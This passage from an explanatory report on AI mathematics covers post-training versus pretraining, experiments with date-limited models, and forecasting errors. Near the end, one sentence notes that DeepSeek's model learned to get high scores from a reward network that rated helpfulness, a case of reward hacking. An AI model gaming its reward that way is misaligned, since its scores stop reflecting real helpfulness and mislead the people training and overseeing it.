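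The researchers compared these records with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation. They measured similarity as the share of cited items that two proofs have in common, which equals 1 minus Porto's distance.

On average, the three Opus runs had a similarity of 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with Heath. Around 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For example, one proposition states that if $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$, then $a+b$ is to $b$ as $c+d$ is to $d$. Euclid derives it from three earlier theorems, while the model worked from the definition of equal ratios.

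Some of this difference arises only because Heath often leaves basic axioms and definitions unstated. But even when the researchers counted only citations of theorems, Opus tended to cite earlier ones than Euclid did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. Opus followed Euclid's argument in finer or coarser steps in about 68% of cases and used a different argument in 27%.

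The evidence for a single AI style is weaker. The 0.68 similarity comes from comparing one model with itself, and the comparison with humans uses only one text. Two human authors might also have a similarity of only 0.37. The newer models also differed from each other. Fable took a different route from Euclid in 7% of its proofs, and Astra did so in 35%.

Li and colleagues suggest that people cite established theorems partly to save mental effort. This fits Gowers's point that a fast system has less reason to save effort, but the resulting proofs can be harder to read. Opus's proofs averaged 568 words and Fable's 702, while Astra's averaged 375, closer to Heath's 314.

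### Strengths and weaknesses

Mathematicians' accounts of using AI go out of date within months. In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI that the hardest problems models could solve were about as hard as contest problems. But after the first batch of First Proof in February, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). According to The Algorithmic Bridge, his January view was obsolete by May.

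Models' clearest advantage is breadth of knowledge. In January, Litt thought that they knew more than any person in some subjects but that a graduate student with the same knowledge could do more with it. By November 14, Freedman's *Mathematicians* (2026) described them as "equally at home in all fields". The unit distance disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Litt also pointed out that the few leading models tend to solve the same problems, whereas human mathematicians differ a lot in what they can prove. So a single model may know more than any one mathematician, while the profession as a whole has a wider range of approaches.

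Models are also fast. In May, Gowers judged that a result GPT-5.5 Pro had found in under two hours would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). Checking the output can take much longer. In *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2026), the geometer Aaron Pixton describes a model's four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on lemmas with sketchy or incorrect arguments. He spent a few days on them before replacing them with his own argument.

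*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, July 19, 2026) reports a test of models on long proofs about Banach spaces, which have a notion of length and are often infinite-dimensional. Specialists chose five hard problems, and GPT-5.5 Pro searched for the proofs without mathematical guidance. Four of the proofs were essentially correct. The fifth, which takes up 50 pages in the final paper, had the right structure and most of the details, but people had to reorganize it and fill in missing arguments.

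The same project ran an automated search through 1,433 papers for open questions. It produced 126 claimed solutions and 102 claimed counterexamples that nobody had reviewed. People reviewed 41 other outputs and found 31 correct. Counterexamples made up 45% of the unreviewed claims, about twice their share in October, so the share seems to depend heavily on which problems the model is given.

A model doesn't get tired or bored, but it may stop early unless its prompt tells it to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its prompt told it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In January, Litt thought the main obstacle to good autonomous research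 was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months.

There is much less evidence that models can choose good questions. The questions in the Banach search came from human-written papers. Pixton found that models had trouble with open-ended requests such as finding "a good formula for X", which make up much of his work. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urged mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to mathematics, not just predict what will happen. That is an argument for people to keep choosing the questions, but it isn't evidence that models couldn't learn to choose them well.

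Forming definitions is a related skill. Models may struggle with open-ended requests for the same reason that their published results contain no new theories. Litt said in January that mathematicians develop philosophies and analogies that models hadn't yet shown. But he wondered whether these just compress many ideas into a form people can digest.

Pixton found that models were still poor at explaining mathematics. Their summaries either buried the important points in detail or left out so much that they became wrong. They were more useful to him for checking whether he had missed something simple. According to the Banach project's report, GPT-5.5 Pro called steps "immediate" when they still needed checking, but newer models seemed to write more clearly.

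The models are better at finding sources than at crediting them. The Banach search found 256 apparently open questions that existing papers had already answered. But the model sometimes attributed theorems to the wrong source, and some answers in First Proof came close to plagiarism.

Estimates of how much the tools improve productivity vary widely. In January, Litt doubted that the gain was more than a percent or two. In August, Pixton put his own gain at no more than about 15%. On October 27, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated 50% in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. If AI did part of a mathematician's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, a 15% gain would mean it did 13% of the work, and a 50% gain would mean it did a third. The estimates therefore depend on how each person spends their time as well as on the models. Pixton, for example, is limited mainly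 by his own understanding, which he builds mostly by thinking about the problem himself or talking to other mathematicians.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Comparing models with people on the same exam can also mislead. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these results revealed little about new abilities because of the particular problems on that year's exam.

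Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Solving the five easier problems therefore didn't require anything new, and failing to solve the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

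The medals did show an improvement in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and wrote complete proofs for five problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, had four attempts at each problem, and for each attempt it wrote 32 solutions and picked the best itself. It solved one of those five problems and came close on two others. These results suggest that extra test-time compute could get an existing model much of the way to a medal.

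The models' proofs differed from human ones in places. The easiest problem involved covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Chen's solution uses this in one sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Litt distrusts human solving time as a measure of difficulty, which complicates any comparison that gives models and mathematicians equal time. Olympiad contestants have about an hour and a half per problem and know that a limited set of techniques will be enough. A professional mathematician might take longer over the same problem, with less motivation and more freedom to experiment. In the second batch of First Proof, the organizers ran the queries themselves and gave every AI system 24 hours, Harvard FAS reports. That made the systems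 easier to compare with one another, but no mathematicians worked on the problems under the same limit.

Comparing models and mathematicians at equal cost would help to show when a model could do a mathematician's work more cheaply. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That would pay for a few days to a month of work by a mathematician who costs an employer $10,000 a month. But nobody has paid mathematicians to try the same 4,000 problems, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training the model and checking its proofs.

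Comparing models with humans over an equal number of attempts requires deciding whether to count the attempts of one mathematician or of many. Mathematicians had worked on the unit distance conjecture for 80 years, so a model that makes a thousand attempts is more like a research community than like one person.

Equal access to the literature may be the hardest condition to arrange. A mathematician can use a library and ask colleagues, and a model can search the web. Turning off web search doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, which is far more than any person could remember.

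## Experiments that control what a model has seen

Suppose a base model never uses a certain proof technique in 1,000 attempts, but uses it regularly after reinforcement learning. Whether this training created the skill depends on what was in the pretraining data. If the data contained thousands of proofs that use the technique, the training probably just made the model more likely to use something it had already learned. If the data contained none, the training must have built the skill from something else. For most models, nobody outside the developer can inspect the pretraining data, and even the developer may not know whether the technique appears in it, since nobody can read trillions of tokens.

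To get around this, researchers can write all the training data themselves, or leave out everything written after a certain date.

### Training data made from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program draws a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then turns it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo. The number of operations in the graph sets the difficulty.

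Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

| Operations in test problem | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
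| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | None, whatever the model practiced on |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Improves after practice on 11 to 14 operations |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Improves after practice on 11 to 14 operations |

The largest gain was 42%. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't have this effect, as one would expect if a model needs some successes to learn from.

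This explains a good part of the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested competition mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while many of the groups that reported new abilities used made-up tasks. Zhang and colleagues got both results from the same base model by changing the problems. However, they used only 128 attempts, so some of the expansion might disappear with more.

They also varied how much of a topic the model had seen. Pretraining included problems of every difficulty in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds, with up to 20 operations. The model learned to solve harder problems of the second kind, even those with 20 operations, when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0% or 0.1%.

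So the model could learn to build long solutions in a setting where it had seen only the simplest steps, but it did need to have seen those steps. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, or roughly a thousand books, far more than people have written about most specialized techniques. A larger model may need much less, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, checked each step of a model's work to see what it had learned. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing short strings with single symbols. If "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to shrink a long string to one particular symbol, and the reward depended on the final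 symbol and the format.

The model could write at most 256 tokens, which was enough for a step-by-step solution only at the easiest of five levels. Of the 16 test problems at each level, the base model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 within 1,024 attempts, from easiest to hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step, and reused them across problems.

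No shortcut of this kind appeared in the pretraining data, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that a model never saw. The length limit complicates the comparison, because with more room the base model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time. It probably wouldn't have solved most of them, since it failed on six of the 16 problems where the slow method fit within the limit.

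Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, and the researchers explain why. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes that kind of step more or less likely in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid step appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $\tfrac12-\tfrac56=-\tfrac13$, so GRPO discourages it. Imitation trains the model to copy the whole successful attempt, including the invalid step.

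The arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. Shortcuts emerged reliably only when the data contained long runs of shrinking steps. A control model whose data contained such steps about as often, but more scattered, rarely learned shortcuts. Knowing which topics a pretraining set covers therefore isn't enough to predict what a model can learn through reinforcement learning.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using made-up symbols for the gates. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long for this method, with 40 circuits per level. The model rarely solved a circuit within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that the training problems had never required, applying it correctly in seven of nine circuits. But nobody outside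 Alibaba knows what Qwen's training data contained about logic, so this result has the weakness the invented language was meant to avoid.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved partway through pretraining. It reports that early reinforcement learning can expand what a model produces, and that well-chosen pretraining data matters more than the model's size.

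All these tasks have a small set of rules, so a model that varies its steps at random will soon find a useful shortcut. Research mathematics has far more possible shortcuts, and most of them don't help. The experiments show that capabilities can expand, but not how often this happens in research mathematics.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

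The answer would be easy to check. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the right equations give that number.

The choice of cutoff year makes a big difference. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. *The Coherence Principle* (2026), which proposes judging theories by how well they fit established ones, calculates that its method would have strongly disfavored general relativity given the physics of 1900, but favored it once special relativity was established.

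Even a success wouldn't settle the dispute about training, because it wouldn't show whether the discovery came from pretraining, post-training or search. A test on one theory also can't show how often a model would succeed.

An experiment proposed on an online forum would come closer to settling the dispute. It would train a model without anything published after a chosen date in an obscure branch of mathematics with few applications, then guide the model through the later discoveries one at a time. Each discovery would be a small step, but together they would be too much to work out at once, so the model would have to keep using concepts it had just formed. Later results from an obscure branch are also less likely to appear in training material on other subjects. However, whoever chooses each step already knows the later discoveries, so the guidance could give them away.

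Hiding the later work from a modern model would be cheaper. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for proposing research ideas, limited the system's searches to papers from before 2026. Its developers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models knew nothing of later papers.

Disguising the question is unreliable too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's ether theory. Accuracy fell from 87% with the real names to 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced every name. On relativity, however, the model was still right 100% of the time, probably because it recognized the equations. Relativity is therefore a particularly poor test for a model that has already read about it.

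### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest, which read only English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained another, TypewriterLM, and compared several such models on grade-school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%:

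| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

The modern Qwen3-4B got 77.4%. None of the old-text models is anywhere near deriving general relativity.

Talkie should never have read about a digital computer, but it managed a little programming. Levine and colleagues put some Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and talkie changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Models trained on modern text did far better, though the old-text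 models improved slowly as they got larger.

GPT-1900 was trained on physics with reinforcement learning. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version, says the model was given evidence such as the photoelectric effect and had to work out why 19th-century physics couldn't account for it. The model scored 0.58 on its developer's own test. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that ends just before special relativity. Comparing the two could show how much a few more years of physics help, if the models were strong enough.

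### How such a test can mislead

The first obstacle is that talkie may fail to find a theory simply because it is a weak model. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what Olmo 3 used, and much of the text is full of scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on machine-scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Some automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

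Researchers can check the result by training a second model on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computation, as Levine and colleagues did. If the modern model can't reproduce the derivation either, even though its training text covers general relativity, the old-text model's failure isn't evidence about discovery.

The form of the test also affects the results. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. A model might therefore give the right theory a high probability without being able to produce it.

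Information from after the cutoff date also leaks into training data. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced a leak about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalog that dated a series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model "includes some post-1900 data".

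Later knowledge can leak into a model through its tokenizer and post-training as well as through documents. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can carry later knowledge if its developers built it from modern text, because it gives compact tokens to words that became common only later. In post-training, Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it, and an earlier version answered in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this leakage by allowing only answers made from the words of old documents, plus a few function words.

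It is hard to prove that no text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data, and a single leaked page could be enough to give away the answer to a test with one famous answer. TypewriterLM correctly recalled at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but only 6.2% of earlier ones, so the low figure partly reflects poor recall in general. Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts accounts of each year. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found that predictions got worse for later years, but they also got worse in models of old text that had no such cutoff.

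The question can give away part of the answer. GPT-1900 was told in training which observations contradicted the old physics, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzles mattered. Asking for a theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit would give a similar hint. Asking a model to prove a theorem reveals that the theorem is true, which can save much of the work, as the unit distance conjecture showed.

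Finally, some discoveries are already close to being made at the cutoff date. David Hilbert and Albert Einstein were both working on the equations of general relativity in November 1915. In November 2026, near-simultaneous proofs separated major classes in algebraic complexity theory, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). When several people reach a result at about the same time, published work has probably brought it within reach, so a model that also reaches it has made a smaller advance than the result's fame suggests.

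### One base model, four versions

A better experiment would give a date-limited model the test suggested earlier for open problems, which compares the base and post-trained versions with and without a large search. It would use many theorems instead of one theory, and a later cutoff, so that there is more text and less of it comes from bad scans. It could work like this:

1. Train a base model and its tokenizer on text from before 2011. Test for leaks with facts that nobody could deduce, such as the names of later prizewinners.
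2. Draw 1,000 theorems at random from those that people first proved after 2010 and that use only older concepts. Turn some into false statements, and let the model prove or disprove each one.
3. Teach the model to write Lean, which didn't exist in 2010, using only proofs of older theorems. All four versions start from here.
4. Give one copy reinforcement learning on theorems from before 2011, with Lean as the only judge, and leave another copy as it is.
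5. Test each copy with separate attempts and with a search that checks each step and builds on partial proofs.

Lean's library would need the same cutoff, because it contains later theorems and definitions.

A fair compute budget has to include training. Suppose the reinforcement learning uses as much compute as generating 5 billion tokens, or 5 million tokens for each of 1,000 theorems. If the total budget is 10 million tokens per theorem, the untrained versions can use all of it for answering and the trained ones only half. Since a developer can reuse a trained model on other problems, the experiment should also compare the versions when each has 10 million tokens per theorem for answering.

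These invented results show what different outcomes would support:

| Plain | More search | Post-training | Both | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 140 | 155 | Sharpening, if search and training solve mostly the same theorems |
| 40 | 60 | 150 | 300 | Expansion, with training also making search more useful |
| 40 | 200 | 45 | 205 | Search adds a lot and this training adds little |
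| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Nothing, because the model is too weak |

As in the earlier experiments, the researchers should count gains and losses theorem by theorem and run the plain version twice to see how many occur by chance.

The untrained copy should then get 100 times the budget, or a billion tokens per theorem, on the theorems that only the trained versions solved, both with and without search. If it solves most of them, training mainly saved computation, as the sharpening side would predict. If it still fails while the trained copy succeeds again on a fresh run, training has enabled the model to find proofs that a very large search of the base model doesn't find. The researchers could then search the whole training set for the method in each proof, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

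Theorems that were about to be proved anyway would be easier for all four versions, so they wouldn't explain a difference between them, but they would affect how impressive the successes are. Sorting the theorems by the year they were first proved would help, because a model that proves only those from 2011 and 2012 may be finishing work that was already under way.

A clear gain from post-training would show that expansion happens in mathematics. Failure to find a gain would be harder to interpret, because the result would apply to only one training recipe and one model size. The model would also have to be large enough to prove research theorems, so probably only a leading developer could afford the experiment.

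## What the answer means for forecasts and for fields outside mathematics

Nobody has run that experiment, so forecasters have to work with weaker evidence. Still, the two views of post-training lead to different predictions about how far a model can improve without a better base model.

### What each view predicts

If post-training only sharpens existing abilities, a trained model's success rate with one attempt should climb toward the share of problems its base model solves within many attempts, then level off even with more training and harder practice problems. If post-training adds new abilities, the success rate should pass that level and keep rising as long as developers can supply more training and harder problems.

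Suppose a base model solves 10% of a set of problems in one attempt and 70% within 1,000 attempts. Post-training that raises the single-attempt figure to 50% fits both views, because they disagree only about what happens near 70%. Anyone making the prediction also has to name a number of attempts, since 100,000 attempts might raise the 70% to 85%.

A score that levels off early isn't evidence of this ceiling either. In the 450-step training run by Yue and colleagues, the single-attempt success rate had almost stopped rising at 28.3%, although the base model could solve 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts. Something other than the ceiling must have limited the score, perhaps the training method or the choice of problems.

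Leading developers don't publish such figures for their base models, so outsiders can't check the exact prediction, only a looser one that progress would slow once developers had made the easy gains from post-training.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

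| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
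| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and genuinely new insights. He also hadn't been sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Not all his forecasts were too low. His forecast of 6 hours for the software tasks seemed on track, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

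Ajeya Cotra made the same mistake more recently. She works at METR, which measures AI abilities by how long tasks take human experts. In January 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate of that task length for the best model had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12, as Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

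These errors are evidence against the prediction that AI progress would stall by 2026. They don't show that post-training adds abilities, because the base models were improving too.

### Pretraining improved at the same time

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower loss is better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 41% on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

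OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. That is close to the sharpening view, although a method that harnesses an ability could still let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

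Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes these figures as support for his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of code.

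The dates help explain the error in Todd's FrontierMath forecast. AI had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, so better pretraining probably contributed little to that part of the error, at least at OpenAI. The rise from 40% to 94% came mostly during the months when pretraining was improving rapidly and post-training was improving as well.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began resolving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. This could mean that post-training needed a better base model to produce such results. But 0.76 can't be a firm threshold. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5's base model scored about the same as GPT-4.5's, which had a loss of about 0.88, and GPT-5.5 still resolved 26% of the conjectures in OEIS Open. Those conjectures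 are mostly obscure, so a lower loss may matter more for famous ones.

### Separating the contributions

A cleaner comparison uses models with similar base models and different post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this comparison as part of Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. He points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks:

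| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to keep scaling up pretraining, using another ten times as much computation according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The model scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

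Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound. This is strong evidence that base models with similar losses can lead to finished models of very different ability. It's much weaker evidence of expansion, because the index doesn't show how many of the same problems GPT-4o's base model would have solved in 1,000 attempts. The reasoning models also used far more computation per answer, and two base models can have the same loss even if one was trained on more worked reasoning.

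Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect across 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the formula

$$\text{score}=a-bL+ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, and $t$ is the release date in years. The fit gives $c=6.9$, so a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher than an earlier one with an equally good base model. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%. Measuring the loss on web text instead of code made little difference.

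The 6.9 points include the effects of everything that changed between releases apart from the loss. Developers of open models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, and gains from this distillation would count toward the 6.9 points even if reinforcement learning had contributed nothing. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

Post-training may give a model new capabilities, or it may only sharpen those the base model already has. As long as base models and post-training both improve, the two views lead to similar forecasts for the next year or so. The forecasts diverge if developers cap pretraining loss, as Pachocki suggests, or can't lower it any further. On the sharpening view, progress would then stall once post-training had used up what the base model could already do. If Ivanov's trend continued, progress would instead go on at about half its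 previous speed, though 18 months of data can't show for how long.

Tests in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning provide another kind of evidence. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models got better at this as the loss of their base models fell, and that some changes to the network's design also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with loss. Post-training, by contrast, most clearly affects long written solutions, as in DeepSeek's experiment.

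The effects of the two improvements can multiply. If each step of the 200-step proof is 90% reliable, the model's success rate is about 7 in 10 billion. If better pretraining lets the model do two steps' work in one equally reliable step, the proof takes 100 steps and the success rate rises to about 1 in 38,000. At that rate, reinforcement learning can find an occasional success and reward it. In such a case, there is no clear way to say what share of the final ability came from post-training, because neither improvement would have been enough alone.

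### How gains grow with more reinforcement learning

The two charts that OpenAI published with o1 allow a rough estimate. Both show accuracy on the AIME rising along a nearly straight line as computation grows on a logarithmic scale, but the line for training is only about half as steep as the line for thinking time. If 100 times as much thinking raises a score from 20% to 80%, the same gain from training would take

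$$100^2=10{,}000$$

times as much computation. On this estimate, each further gain from reinforcement learning soon becomes very expensive.

The estimate leaves out two advantages of training. A developer pays for training once, while users pay for longer thinking with every question. Training can also raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. In AISI's tests with large token budgets, for example, the oldest models leveled off on FrontierMath while most of the later ones kept improving. A straight line through 2024 data also doesn't account for better methods. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

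Longer tasks may still make reinforcement learning less efficient. In pretraining, the model learns from its prediction of every token. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model receives one reward per attempt, whether the attempt takes about 9,000 tokens of reasoning, as with R1, or a million, as an agent's might. Developers can reward partial progress, but they need a reliable way to judge it, which is easier in some fields than in others.

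Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models may show a slowdown before pretraining sped up. The score rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and by 2.9 from o3 to GPT-5, and both intervals between releases were a little under four months. The margins of error for o1 and o3 are a point or more in each direction, so the difference between the two gains could easily be noise.

### Work without exact checks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects that success in mathematics doesn't show that models can reason about everything. His reasons, summarized in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026), are that mathematics gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice problems, while cancer research, military strategy and most everyday decisions don't.

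Marcus is right that this matters for training, as DeepSeek found when its model learned to get high scores from a network that rated helpfulness. Extra computation at answer time also barely improved scores on medical questions in AISI's tests.

Skills learned in fields with reliable ways to check answers can still carry over to other fields. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) summarizes two studies of this transfer. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models in other fields more than supervised fine-tuning did. Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit was uneven, and that models needed more training data to improve on rarer tasks.

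The Remote Labor Index tests the objection on paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people would judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Progress on the Remote Labor Index's freelance tasks was not much slower than progress in mathematics. Scores can't rise above 100%, so it helps to compare the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds grew about 27-fold in 13 months on the Remote Labor Index and about 24-fold in the first nine months of 2026 on FrontierMath. The freelance score should have risen much less if models could make rapid progress only where exact checks exist.

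But skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at such work. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's Erdős problems on every attempt but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same. Even the best model failed on most of the index's projects, although models had by then solved nearly all of FrontierMath.

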